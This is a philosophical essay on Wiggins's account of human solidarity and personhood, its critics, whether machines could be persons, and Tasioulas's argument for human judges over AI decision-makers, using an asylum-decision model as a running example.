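He says that the solidum more or less consists of these requirements:

- Nobody may attack another person without provocation.
- Nobody may take away what another person's life or well-being depends on.
- Anyone who has harmed somebody in these ways must make amends.
- Everyone owes strangers safe conduct and hospitality.

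The words "without provocation" leave room for self-defence. The second requirement covers more than ordinary theft, and Wiggins illustrates it with Shylock's complaint that you take his life when you take the means by which he lives. A government that drives farmers off the only land they have would violate it, even if it followed the proper legal procedures. Reparation and hospitality are positive duties, although Wiggins thinks claims about what we must do are generally more open to dispute than claims about what we must not do.

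As people come to trust one another, they give others ways to ruin them without touching them. A trustee can steal their savings, for example, and a neighbour can destroy their reputation. Wiggins therefore extends his account to fraud, betrayal, slander, false promises and false witness, which he holds can be forbidden in the same sense as murder, provided that the comparison with an assault is sound.

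An asylum applicant who really is in danger could appeal directly to the solidum, as a stranger asking for safe conduct. But the list doesn't cover who should decide her case. The people Wiggins thanked for comments on the lecture include Tasioulas, who later brought solidarity into the debate about machines.

### Why "forbidden" does not mean "very bad"

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross said that "right" does not stand for a form of value, and Wiggins adds that "forbidden" does not stand for a form of disvalue. Suppose a gunman says that he will kill five strangers unless you kill one. If "forbidden" meant "extremely bad", we could give each killing a score of minus 100, and one killing would be better than five. Wiggins objects that, on this way of thinking, you might have to do anything, however bad, to stop other people from doing more of it. He does not deny that crimes have bad results,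 but he holds that the prohibition comes before any comparison of results, so the worse result of refusing does not cancel it.

Wiggins explains this by saying that forbidden acts threaten the basis of morality, which is mutual recognition and people's trust in certain agreements. Such an act may damage that basis alone or together with many others like it. A consequentialist will notice that this damage sounds like a bad consequence. If murder damages the basis of morality, five murders presumably damage it more than one, so on this reasoning you should kill one person to prevent the five murders.

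Wiggins can avoid this reply if the damage lies in the killer's relation to his victim. You cannot treat the stranger as someone who may refuse and also kill her because of the numbers. This reading fits his remark that it is "morally and reasonably impossible" to recognise that you owe it to each human being not to assault them and then accept something seriously comparable to assault for the sake of a total. It also fits his insistence that what a person does, and the spirit in which they do it, matter as well as the results.

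Solidarity therefore limits what people may do in the name of the general good, a limit that Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one does not supply. A dam might bring cheap electricity to two million people but flood the farms of 3,000 families. Bentham's rule requires a planner to count the farmers' losses fairly, but still lets him take everything they have if the total gain is large enough. Wiggins observes that the rule at most gives everyone a more equal risk of being the one to lose. John Stuart Mill saw that the pursuit of the greatest happiness could ruin minorities, and Wiggins regrets that Mill did not change his principle.

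His own examples include forcing a whole generation to sacrifice itself for later ones, and development policies that open poor countries to unrestricted trade, turn their farms over to export crops and push people off the land. The officials who carry out such a plan may do nothing that anyone already regards as a crime. When defenders of these policies say that there will always be winners and losers, Wiggins answers that they should look for another plan, compensate people and proceed more patiently. He does not object to adding up benefits as such. A hospital choosing between two scanners can buy the one that will help more patients, because neither choice robs anybody of what they live by.

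The limit is harder to apply between these extremes. A trade agreement may close a factory where 500 people work, and a new supermarket may put a grocer out of business. Both take away somebody's livelihood, but few people would compare the supermarket to an assault. Wiggins relies on the comparison without giving a test for when it holds. If nobody builds the dam, people without electricity may die in badly equipped clinics. Their deaths count for less on his view only because the solidum consists mostly of leaving people alone and does not include rescue.

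In the case of the hijacked airliner, Wiggins's account suggests a source for the difference between killing people and failing to save them. The passengers can demand that the fighter pilot not attack them. The people on the ground can demand the same of the hijackers, but they want the pilot to rescue them. A sceptic will ask why our stronger reaction to killing should determine what the pilot ought to do.

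Wiggins did not always make the limit absolute. Wiggins (2006), in *Ethics*, had already discussed solidarity within a much longer study of morality. Shebaya's review of the book, also titled *Ethics*, reports his discussion of killing one person to save a hundred. Wiggins accepts that an agent may come to see that she must do something terrible to avoid an even more terrible outcome, but he refuses to call her act right. He thinks some emergencies are intractable. Shebaya replies that there should be a presumption in favour of the better outcome when nothing else settles the matter, and that it would then be right to act on it. But even on Wiggins's account, the agent may have to kill. His prohibition is therefore closer in practice to a very strong pro tanto reason than his talk of the forbidden suggests, although someone who overrides it cannot claim a clear conscience.

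### The horror of killing

Wiggins acknowledges that his account of killing resembles Kant's. Both hold that a murderer disregards someone who could have refused. But in a note to the lecture he suggests that his own version better explains why we gasp and our stomachs turn when we see a deliberate murder. He doubts that we can explain this reaction equally well by saying that the murderer infringes the victim's sovereign will. People do not usually react this way when someone overrides another person's will by opening her letters.

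A Kantian can object that Wiggins has explained the horror people feel at murder but not what makes murder wrong, since an act can be horrifying without being wrong, or wrong without being horrifying. A medical student may feel sick at the first incision in an operation that saves the patient's life, while people don't feel sick at a forged signature that ruins a pensioner. Wiggins expects the charge that his explanation is superficial, and replies that, fully worked out, it could go as deep as the moral facts do. He adds that an account that begins with recognition can also include the victim's will.

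The killing of a baby supports Wiggins's view better. A baby has hardly any will to infringe, yet people are at least as horrified by its killing as by the murder of an adult. We should expect this if the human form is enough to prompt recognition. A Kantian has to reach the same verdict less directly, perhaps by appealing to the rational agent that the baby will become.

### Can a contingent feeling support morality?

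Human beings might have evolved without this response to one another, and in wars and corrupt societies they can lose it quickly. Wiggins still places it at the core of morality, because he is describing morality's roots, not its foundations. It is a contingent fact that we respond in this way, and in his view the same fact allows us to have a morality at all. But the conclusions we reach as creatures who respond this way need not be contingent too. We can judge that murder would be wrong even among people who had stopped minding it, because we make the judgement with the morality we have.

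Wiggins answers the complaint that the response is also very slight by comparing it to the atmosphere, which is as thin relative to the earth as the skin of a large cooking apple is to the rest of the apple. The atmosphere sustains life despite everything that billions of people send up into it, though whether it can go on doing so is also contingent. He thinks that knowing how fragile solidarity is may strengthen us.

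In *Ethics*, Wiggins had to face the variety of human moral codes, which seems to count against any shared response. In *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and ‘Des Cannibales’*, Etinson (2022) contrasts his strategy with Korsgaard's argument that anyone who values anything must implicitly value humanity. Wiggins relies instead on concerns that human beings have in common, and looks for evidence in Michel de Montaigne's essay about the Tupinambá of Brazil. According to Montaigne, the Tupinambá treated their prisoners of war well for a long time, then hacked each one to death in front of an assembly and ate him. Montaigne thought this barbarous, but less so than the torture of living people in the French wars of religion. Wiggins points out that the Tupinambá acted for reasons Europeans could understand, such as revenge, and that Europeans could recognise their courage and loyalty as virtues.

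The example shows that two very different peoples could understand each other, but it is less encouraging about solidarity. The captive had lived among the people who killed him, so they had plenty of time to recognise him as one of themselves, and Montaigne describes a public ceremony with no sign that the spectators recoiled. Wiggins can say that war had suspended their response. But if a whole community can suspend it so calmly, the response explains less about how people will behave than the billboard example suggests. Wiggins thought it more useful to ask which moral verdicts people could come to agree on through reasonable persuasion than which they already share.

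The American philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed *Ethics* in the *Times Literary Supplement* in October 2006, more than a year before the Kansas lecture. As Oppy notes in *Secular Philosophy and the Religious Temperament*, the review was reprinted in a collection of Nagel's essays as *Wiggins on Human Solidarity* (2010). Nagel's own theory of concern for others suggests a serious objection to Wiggins. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that reason requires us to take other people's interests into account, whatever we feel. Someone who accepts this will say that Wiggins has the order wrong, that murder horrifies us because we grasp a reason against it, and that the reason would remain if the horror faded.

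Nagel and Wiggins agree more about what morality requires. Cottingham (2024), reviewing a later book by Nagel, quotes him as saying that "the inviolability of the individual facing us" overrides the claims of people we could help by sacrificing that individual. Cottingham adds that this sense of inviolability might wear away if future generations came to think in more consequentialist terms. Nagel believes in reasons that do not depend on our feelings, so for him those generations could be making a mistake by any standard, while Wiggins can say that they would be mistaken by our standards.

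Nagel also takes immediate reactions seriously. In *Types of Intuition*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he recalls that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire could not bring himself to falsely promise a prisoner who was certain to die that he would live, although there were strong practical reasons to lie. Nagel thinks that even people who believe Hampshire should have lied can feel what held him back. Wiggins would count the false promise among the acts comparable to an assault.

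### People who do not respond

Some people seem to feel no resistance to harming others. Critics might add that biology has done away with the idea of a fixed human nature, so that Hume's "human constitution" is only a statistical construct. Wiggins grants that every species contains a mass of individual variation. If we measured each of the dispositions that Hume relies on and plotted the results as bell curves, a small minority might repeatedly appear at the low end. Wiggins says that this would not matter, because his account needs to be right only about the vast majority, for whom morality is a normal option under favourable conditions. If an egoist from the low end complains that it is unfair of the rest to defend themselves in the name of morality, Wiggins asks what the egoist could mean by "unfair", since he is appealing to a standard that he claims not to share.

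This deals with the egoist's complaint but gives him no reason to behave better. Shebaya thinks the account has even less to offer Hume's "sensible knave", who is glad that morality exists and keeps its rules except when he can profit by breaking them unnoticed. Wiggins can explain why there should be a practice of morality, but the knave wants to know why he should follow it even then. Wiggins rejects part of this demand because he holds that a moral reason can be real even if other motives sometimes defeat it, so moral philosophy does not have to supply a reason that would always move everybody.

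Slavery is a more troubling case because it involved whole societies, not just a few outliers. Wiggins claimed in *Ethics* that once reformers had raised the moral question about the slave trade, there was "nothing else to think" but that it was inhumane and degrading. In *Good reasons to be in two minds*, Blackburn (2006) objects that slavery had sincere defenders, starting with Aristotle. They could have admitted that it was degrading and still held that enslaved people were not fully human.

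Wiggins could reply that the slave owners' behaviour refutes this. They gave their slaves complicated orders, punished them for disobedience and feared that they would rebel, and nobody treats a billboard that way. So the owners recognised other people and then refused to give them what recognition requires. But Wiggins also writes that people needed contact between wider groups to see the oneness of humankind behind unfamiliar faces. This suggests that people partly have to learn recognition, which fits badly with the idea that it comes almost independently of any moral education.

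### One of us

When Wiggins describes the passer-by as "one of us" who may consent or refuse, he appeals both to her being human and to her having certain abilities, though a being could have one without the other. Derpmann (2021), in *the solidum in solidarity*, argues that only her abilities explain why we owe her respect. If we owe people respect because they can consent or refuse, it makes no difference that we share this ability, and an intelligent being from another planet that had it would have an equal claim on us. Derpmann thinks that real solidarity depends instead on a tie that only some people share, as when a striking nurse supports other nurses because they are nurses like her. On this view, fellowship with everybody is as empty as friendship with everybody.

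Wiggins could settle the dispute about the word by giving his idea another name, and he would lose little. The point about abilities matters more, because it threatens the claim that being human has special importance. He could accept the point and extend the solidum to the visitor from another planet. He often writes of "personal beings", which would allow this. But he also says that the human form prompts recognition, and this part of the account is worth keeping because it covers babies and people with severe brain damage, who can't consent or refuse and who lack dignity under some Kantian theories.

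In *Solidarity*, Rowan Williams (2023), a former Archbishop of Canterbury, offers another way of including them. He distrusts the idea that we understand one another immediately, because it makes us likely to assume that others want what we want. He bases solidarity instead on the ways in which people make sense of the world they share. This includes people who have little or no speech, since they too find their way through their surroundings and express something by how they do it. His warning applies more to hospitality than to assault, because a host can easily misjudge what a stranger needs but requires little insight to know that she does not want to be hit.

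Animals are a harder case, and Wiggins does not discuss what we owe them. We don't step round a sleeping dog as we would step round a billboard, and many people are sickened by the sight of someone beating a dog. If such reactions reveal a prohibition in the human case, it is not obvious why they wouldn't reveal one here. Wiggins says that he has not tried to derive every categorical obligation from solidarity, so cruelty to animals could be forbidden for some other reason. But then being human would not be necessary for that kind of protection.

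### Is it too little?

Someone who walks past a drowning stranger has not attacked him or taken anything from him. If the list of requirements is nearly complete, she may have given him everything he could demand of her simply as a human being. Many people will find this hard to accept. *Why Me?* (Buss 2024) discusses a far more demanding ideal of human solidarity, under which we would be critical of putting ourselves first even when doing so is morally permissible. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as Derpmann presents him, also treats solidarity as trying to promote other people's welfare, and treats the prohibitions as matters of justice.

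Wiggins deliberately kept the solidum small. In his view, the passer-by who ignores the drowning man can still be callous and blameworthy, because benevolence also belongs to morality. Shebaya reports that *Ethics* distinguishes four kinds of moral concern: aversion to forbidden acts, cooperative benevolence, a more general beneficence, and the observance of shared practices. In the lecture, solidarity mainly explains the first. Wiggins allows that a properly directed benevolence may give people in extreme poverty what only a friend could otherwise expect.

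Wiggins also thinks it dangerous to expect more of solidarity. In 1909 the French economist Charles Gide predicted that people's solidarity would spread from the family to the city, the nation and finally all humanity, and that conflicts between loyalties would fade as it did. Wiggins objects that solidarity with other human beings as such is very old, and that it can never replace people's ties to their families and towns. If we treat the claims of all humanity as the whole of morality, those ties begin to look arbitrary and then meaningless, although much of the help people receive depends on them.

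This answers the critics who want solidarity to grow into general philanthropy, but it is a weaker answer to the case of the drowning man. He is not asking for friendship, and the passer-by could recognise his need as immediately as an attack on him. Wiggins already includes hospitality to strangers among the things that everyone owes, and a traveller may need shelter for the night less urgently than the drowning man needs a hand. If hospitality belongs in the solidum, there is a strong case for adding easy rescue. The boundary would then depend on what people urgently need from one another as well as on what they must not do.

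## Wiggins on persons and shared human nature

Wiggins had been working on the question of what a person is for more than thirty years when he called the passer-by "one of us". He argued at length in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (1976) that a person is a sort of animal, and he developed the idea in *Sameness and Substance Renewed* (2001) and the essays collected in *Continuants* (2016). His subject was what persons are, not who should make decisions about them. But if he is right, an asylum official shares a human nature with the applicant that a model lacks, however well the model decides.

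### Locke's definition and its repair

John Locke wrote in the 1690s that a person is a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". The definition does not mention a body. On Locke's view, you are the person who planted a certain fig tree if your consciousness reaches back to the planting, which usually means you remember it. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince.

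Wiggins thinks Locke was right to make memory and self-awareness central, but that memory alone cannot settle personal identity. He imagines seeming to remember locking his back door when a neighbour locked it after he had left. If seeming to remember were enough, he would be the same person as his neighbour. So the memory has to be real, and Wiggins follows Max Deutscher and C. B. Martin, who argued that a real memory depends on a trace the event left. Since a trace needs matter to carry it, Wiggins concludes that only a physical being can have real memories, and that memory belongs with other abilities, such as perceiving, wanting and moving about.

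If memory determined identity, one person could also have two successors. If a stream of consciousness divided, two people might later remember planting the fig tree. By that standard, each of them would be the planter, so they would have to be the same person as each other, even while they behaved differently. People can also lose their memory without ceasing to exist. When the dancer Vaslav Nijinsky was in the last stages of madness, his friends tried to revive his memory with music from the ballets he had danced in. Wiggins thinks this was obviously still Nijinsky, although a strict memory test would imply that he was somebody else.

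He therefore amends Locke's definition so that a person is any animal whose species has a physical make-up that gives its typical members reason, reflection and the ability to think of themselves as lasting through time. Because the definition refers to typical members, it covers a baby or a patient who will never recover her memory, whatever either can do. The species need not be human. Wiggins is willing to count dolphins as persons, and even a parrot if its behaviour were amazing enough and had a suitable explanation in its brain.

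### Frogs and clocks

Wiggins holds that a person has to be an animal, and that the ability to think and remember is not enough. His argument depends on a distinction between natural kinds, such as frogs, and artefacts, such as clocks.

Wiggins adopts an idea about natural kinds from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Something is a frog if the best true scientific theory would group it with normal specimens of frogs. People could talk about frogs before they knew that tadpoles turn into them, and when they found out, they learned more about the same animals. Nobody could discover what a clock is in this way, because clocks can be made of almost anything and work very differently from one another, and no law of nature applies to clocks as such. A clock is a device for telling the time, and people settled that by deciding what they wanted clocks for.

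The difference matters for identity when parts change. If a repairer takes six watches apart and mixes up the parts, there may be no point in arguing about which watch is which. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the crew replace the planks one by one, and somebody builds a second ship from the discarded planks. An antiquarian may say the rebuilt ship is the original, while a priest who needs a working ship for a ceremony prefers the repaired one. Research into the nature of ships won't settle their dispute, but a biologist can tell whether a frog is the same animal by following its life.

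Hardly anyone thinks their own identity is a matter for decision, as a ship's may be. We also seem to learn what persons are by meeting them. Ferner (2014), in *Metaphysics and Biology*, a study of Wiggins's account, quotes his list of what persons typically do, which includes feeling, imagining, carrying out projects, acquiring a character as they age, and being happy or miserable. Wiggins deliberately left the list unfinished. He accepted, though, that "person" is not simply the name of a species, and compared it to "vegetable", which groups plants of several natural kinds because people eat them.

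Ferner doubts that the way people use the word "person" can support so much. He draws on the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who traced the idea of a person through masks and ritual roles, Roman legal status and Christian teaching about the soul. If the idea was put together from such different sources, the way we use the word may not reveal any single thing that persons are. The law still calls companies persons, though they are not animals. Wiggins has a partial answer, because he wrote not only that by "person" we mean a sort of animal, but also that for the purposes of morality this is the best thing for us to mean. To defend that recommendation, he has to show that the alternatives are worse.

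### If persons were ours to define

If we drop the reference to an animal from the definition of "person" and keep only the list of abilities, the word works like "clock" and applies to anything that meets the specification. Wiggins argues that people could then be altered by any means, to suit any stable political arrangement, and remain no less persons as long as they still met the specification.

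For example, the staff of a windowless warehouse might become depressed. Their employer could put in windows and shorten the shifts, or give them a drug that stops them minding. The drugged workers would still think, remember and make plans, so they would still be persons by the specification. We might explain what is wrong with the drug by saying that human beings need daylight and company even if they have stopped wanting them. Wiggins thinks we cannot do without this distinction between what people need by nature and what they happen to want. A manager who aims only to satisfy as many wants as possible has no use for the distinction, and the drug may satisfy more wants for the same money than windows would.

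Wiggins returned to this worry in 2001, when he considered what would happen if surgeons replaced people's organs on a massive scale. In a passage that Ferner quotes, he feared that we would come to think of a human person less as a living being that determines its own ends and more as something like an artefact that is ours to repair, reshape and "even to reconceive".

In the 1976 paper, Wiggins described the idea he feared as "Man as his own creature or tool". He did not connect it with Kant's rule against using people merely as means, but the connection is easy to make. A tool gets its purpose from whoever made or uses it, and anything that does the job as well can replace it. Someone who regarded persons as artefacts could therefore sensibly ask what they are for.

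A Kantian might reply that we can define persons by their abilities and still condemn the employer, because he drugged his workers without their consent. This is a good reply, and Wiggins's argument is stronger against utilitarians than against Kantians. He admitted that it contained too much guesswork and rhetoric. But consent protects people less if the employer can change what they will consent to. If the drug made the workers glad to take the next dose, we would want to know what they were like without it, and to answer that we would again need something like the idea of human nature.

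The asylum office does not redefine the applicant by running her claim through a model. It would come closer to doing so if it counted as fear only what the model could detect, so that an applicant who was terrified but spoke flatly was recorded as unafraid. An office with a rigid checklist could make the same mistake.

### How people understand one another

Wiggins later added another argument for tying persons to human beings, which starts from how we make sense of what others say and do. He took it from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Davidson answered that we have to assume the speaker reasons more or less as we do and mostly believes what we would believe in her place. If a stranger points at a rising river and shouts a word, we guess that it means "flood" or "run", because that is what we would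 shout.

According to Ferner, Wiggins came to describe a person as "a being that both interprets and is interpreted". He thought an interpreter needs more than logic and a view of the same river as the person she is interpreting. She also has to know something about people in general, such as what interests them and what they mind. In *Continuants* he claims that people can interpret one another because they share an animal nature. Tasioulas later used this passage in his case for human judges. Wiggins had put the point more strongly in his lecture "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life", where he said that without a shared neurophysiology people could not share concepts and agree in their evaluations as they do.

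Fear and shame show how this might work, although the examples are not his. A woman on a station platform pats her pockets, turns pale and stares after the departing train. We see that she has left something important on board, and we know roughly how she feels. At a supermarket till, a man's card is refused, and he laughs too loudly and avoids looking at the queue. We can tell that he is ashamed, even though laughter usually means amusement. We understand both people without applying a theory, because we know what it is like to lose something we can't replace, and to have strangers watch us fail at something simple.

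Our understanding in these cases depends on facts about human life. People have bodies that others can hurt, they depend for years on adults who may approve or disapprove of them, and they know that they will die. Someone who lives this kind of life doesn't need to be taught why a threat or a public failure matters. A being with a different constitution would have to work this out without the experience. This last point is an inference from Wiggins's claim, and it leaves open how well such a being could do so.

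McCarthy's example of people who are deaf, mute and blind is consistent with Wiggins's view, because they share everyone else's hunger, pain and long childhood. If Wiggins is right, what they share would explain why they can understand other people, and the example would not show that a computer could do the same.

A shared nature can also mislead us. An official may feel sure that he would remember the date someone threatened to kill him, and so disbelieve an applicant who gets it wrong. If he had studied a few hundred such accounts, he might know that frightened people often confuse dates. A model trained on many thousands of accounts might account for this better than he does. A shared nature gives people a quick and rich understanding of each other, but not always the most accurate one, and a decision-maker without it might be right more often about who is telling the truth.

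### Computers, visitors from space and transplanted brains

The American philosopher Patricia Kitcher (1979) replied to Wiggins in *Natural Kinds and Unnatural Persons*, soon after his paper appeared. She began from the common belief that we might one day recognise extraterrestrials, porpoises or computers as persons. They are built so differently from us that "person" could hardly name a single natural kind. To keep what was attractive in Wiggins's view, she proposed that persons form a kind governed by laws, and she looked for those laws in common-sense psychology. One such law might be that people tend to avoid what frightens them. A creature made of very different material could obey the same laws.

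Wiggins's view can accommodate porpoises, and extraterrestrials if they are animals, so he and Kitcher disagree only about the computer. She can also appeal to Davidson, who argued that psychological categories cut across physiological ones, so that creatures with very different brains could have the same beliefs. Wiggins took his account of interpretation from Davidson, but Davidson's argument is a reason to think that interpretation doesn't require a shared body. Wiggins could answer that a few generalisations about fear and avoidance are too thin to explain why the man at the till laughed. But this shows that an alien would be difficult to understand, not that it wouldn't be a person.

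Neo-Lockeans, who update Locke's theory, argue differently. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker imagined surgeons accidentally putting Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The man who wakes up, usually called Brownson, has Brown's memories and personality. Many people think he is Brown. If he is, Brown has left most of his animal body behind, which suggests that being the same person is a matter of psychology.

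Wiggins was never fully comfortable with this case. Ferner reports that he sometimes accepted that Brownson is Brown, on the ground that the brain carries over Brown's particular human capacities. But he had warned in 1976 that we imagine the operation too easily, because we have seen actors take on other people's characters with greasepaint and props. Brown's smile and temper would have to appear in a face and body that had never had them. The neo-Lockean also needs a further step to get from Brownson to a machine, because the surgeons moved a living human organ.

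Ferner thinks that even ordinary transplants raise a problem for Wiggins. We can take an artefact apart and put it back together, and a patient with a donated heart has begun to resemble one in that respect. Yet we have no trouble interpreting her, and Ferner asks why the subject of interpretation has to be a natural organism. The patient is weak evidence about computers, though, since she still has a human body and a human past. According to the entry on animalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that we are animals still leaves room for persons who are not, such as robots, angels or aliens.

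### Is it a prejudice in favour of our own species?

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" famous in the 1970s, argued that preferring the interests of human beings just because they are human is like preferring the interests of one's own race or sex. Wiggins's view is open to the charge of speciesism, particularly once he explains persons by reference to "us", and he was aware of this. In 1976 he suggested that his theory could give rational grounds for the conviction that robots are not entitled to civil rights, which had previously looked like fear or prejudice.

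The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring human beings in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that human beings matter to us, and that we are the ones asking the question. He did not claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He also rejected the comparison between favouring human beings and racism. Racists have seldom treated "he's white" as a sufficient reason, and have usually added something false, for instance about intelligence, to make it look like one. But decent people do offer "she's a human being" as a reason, and it seems complete without any such addition.

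Williams then imagined that wise and benevolent aliens arrive, study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some people might feel obliged to accept the aliens' argument if it was good. Williams thought the proper response to those people was to ask which side they were on.

His critics can say that this is what makes loyalty dangerous. People in many civil wars have asked one another which side they were on, and have used the answer to justify a great deal of killing. Williams's example seems convincing partly because the aliens want to get rid of us, and most people would resist that even if they thought aliens had equal rights. It doesn't follow that we may ignore the interests of peaceful aliens.

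A better argument for giving weight to species is that it protects people whom other tests leave out. Philosophers who prized rational ability have sometimes denied it to whole groups of people, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery by claiming that some people were unable to deliberate. Wiggins's definition includes everyone with human parents, whatever their abilities. But slave owners denied that the people they owned were fully human, so a test based on species protects people only while it is applied honestly.

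Neither argument is a reason to keep the asylum model from deciding people's cases. Someone firmly on the side of human beings has a good reason to prefer whichever decider sends fewer of them back to danger. Loyalty might still explain why the applicant would like to hear the decision from another human being, but such a preference is weaker than a right.

### Could a machine be a person?

Wiggins's 1976 definition excludes computers. He wrote that a thing must at least be an animal to have feelings, purposes or concerns, though he hedged this with "I think we still think". He allowed that somebody might one day synthesise a higher animal, but said it would not be an automaton. An artificial dog with working organs could therefore have feelings, and an artificial person would need something close to an artificial body.

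His later argument is less strict. Ferner reports that Wiggins did not claim to have proved that all persons must be human, and conceded that we might come to understand beings of other kinds. He instead challenged anyone who believes in non-human persons to describe in detail how we would make sense of them and become attuned to what they feel. This makes machine persons hard to recognise without ruling them out. It also weakens his definition, because if somebody met the challenge for a machine, Wiggins would lose one of his main reasons for insisting that a person must be an animal.

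Language models make the challenge look easier than it is, because their output already includes our words for fear and shame. When readers see "I am ashamed" in that output, they interpret it with the same habits that helped them make sense of the man at the till. Those habits evolved for creatures that blush and have reputations to lose, so they may not give the right result for a model. People could therefore see a person where there is none, or fail to recognise one that doesn't resemble them.

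Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue from political philosophy and do not require a person to be an animal, or even to feel anything. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens count as free and equal because they have two "moral powers": the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without feelings could in principle have both, and that it would then be a person who could make claims on society. They think it would be insulting to test citizens' inner lives before granting them standing, since a woman whose pleasures and pains were unusually faint would still be everyone's equal.

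They do not think today's systems have these powers, or that the powers will appear by themselves as models improve. Engineers would probably have to design systems to have them, and a system's commitments would need to stay stable over time, not just for a few minutes of conversation.

Such a person would also live very differently from us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that it could copy itself, merge its copies or return to an earlier version, and ask how many votes it should have. Wiggins worried about this kind of splitting in 1976. He thought that if people regularly divided, we would lose the idea of an individual life, in which someone becomes who she is through good and bad fortune. He doubted that the concept of a person could survive this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude instead that a society with two kinds of persons would need new principles of justice.

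The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a being could be entitled to fair treatment without sharing enough of our life to understand us in the way Wiggins describes. If the asylum model became a person in Rawls's sense, the applicant would owe it respect, but she could still say that it was not one of us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that the difficulty in understanding might be one-sided. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably be better at reasoning about our point of view than we would be at reasoning about its own. The model might then understand the applicant fairly well, while she understood little about it.

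### Could giving it the job wrong the machine?

Suppose the asylum model is a person, and the office that built it to decide claims runs it day and night without asking whether it minds. By Kleingeld's test, the office uses the model merely as a means unless the office makes this use depend on the model's genuine consent.

The engineers might try to avoid the problem by training the model to love the work. But a person in Rawls's sense can revise her view of what is worth doing. If the training left the model unable to want anything else, it would not be a person on this account. A model that could come to want something else might later stop agreeing to the work, even if it is enthusiastic now, and the office would then have to let it stop.

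It would not help the office to say that it made the model for this purpose. Parents may have a child in the hope that she will take over the farm, and bring her up to enjoy farming. They do nothing wrong as long as she can leave. For Wiggins, a purpose can define a clock but not a person, so if the model were a person, its builders' purpose would not define it.

Assigning someone a role without asking is not always wrong, as when states summon jurors. But jurors serve for a limited time, can ask to be excused, and live under the laws they help to apply. A model with no vote, no days off and no way to resign would be closer to a slave than a juror. The office could avoid this risk by using a system without the two moral powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want AI companies and governments to decide deliberately whether to create artificial persons, and to pay for research into how close their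 systems are to having those powers.

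## Tasioulas's case for human judges

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas has tried to say exactly what a person loses when a machine judges her correctly. He gave robot judges only a couple of paragraphs in his 2022 essay, then developed those into a full argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023). There he discusses machines that replace judges rather than advise them, and he focuses on appeal judges, whose main task is to apply the law to a given set of facts.

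Tasioulas accepts that machine judges would have attractions. Some 30 million cases are waiting in India's courts and 100 million in Brazil's, and it is hard to win votes by promising to spend more on courts. He also sets aside the most familiar objections, which concern mercy and equity. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, warned that people may feel they are facing "an infernal machine" that will not respond to pleas for mercy. Equity means departing from a rule when it would cause an injustice that its makers did not foresee. Tasioulas wants to examine machines at the task that should suit them best, which is applying rules consistently.

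### The case for looking only at results

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks a judge's method doesn't matter if the results are good. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposed that we in principle accept a program as a judge if it can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is safe from hackers. A panel of expert lawyers would decide which opinions were more persuasive. This is a legal version of Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's.

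Tasioulas distinguishes between complying with a rule, which means letting it guide you, and merely conforming to it. A driver stuck in a traffic jam conforms to the speed limit even if he has never seen the sign. Volokh is content if an AI judge's decisions conform to the law. Tasioulas quotes him as saying that "what matters is the result, not the process".

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, takes a similar view. He uses the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. He is right that machines can use other methods, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But litigants may want something besides the correct result, unlike air passengers, who mostly want to arrive.

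Tasioulas's example is choosing a spouse. A wise parent or a government data analyst might choose better than you would, but you still have a reason to make the choice yourself, because your own choice has process value. It doesn't follow that a human judge's decision has process value too, because litigants don't decide their own cases, whether the judge is a person or a program.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony grant that people often want to talk face to face with someone who has the discretion to make an exception for them. Tasioulas objects that a machine judge would deprive people of something valuable even when the right decision is simply to follow the rule.

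### The rule of law and rational autonomy

Tasioulas takes his idea of the rule of law from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. It is a "thin" idea, meaning that it leaves out democracy and human rights. Laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and they must apply only to future conduct. Officials must also follow them, a requirement that Fuller called congruence. For example, if a sign says that parking is free after six, wardens must not fine people for parking at seven.

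One reason for choosing the thin idea is that it is the version machines are most likely to satisfy. A program does not take bribes or get tired, so it might achieve more congruence than human judges.

For Tasioulas, the purpose of congruence is to respect rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh reasons for ends as well as means, and commit oneself to a decision. A shopkeeper who reads that she may open on Sundays can hire staff and order stock. If a court fines her anyway, it has made her planning pointless. Dignity enters Tasioulas's argument here, with Fuller's description of departures from the rule of law as "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent".

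A reliable machine would let the shopkeeper plan just as well, so Tasioulas needs a further argument. He asks whether only a decider with rational autonomy can fully respect it in other people. He thinks machines lack this autonomy, because even the advanced systems that computer scientists such as Stuart Russell imagine would only be good at achieving goals that someone else gave them.

To show what people would miss, Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*. A slave doctor, who mostly treats other slaves, has learned by trial and error. He prescribes a treatment without explaining it and hurries off to the next patient. A free doctor studies the causes of disease and talks with the patient and his friends, learning from them too. He prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should have preambles explaining their purpose.

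Tasioulas thinks that machine learning resembles the slave doctor's training. But the slave doctor is human, so having a human decide is clearly not enough. Tasioulas argues that the slave doctor has rational capacities but fails to use them properly, whereas the machine has none. From this he derives three things that a litigant loses.

### Explainability

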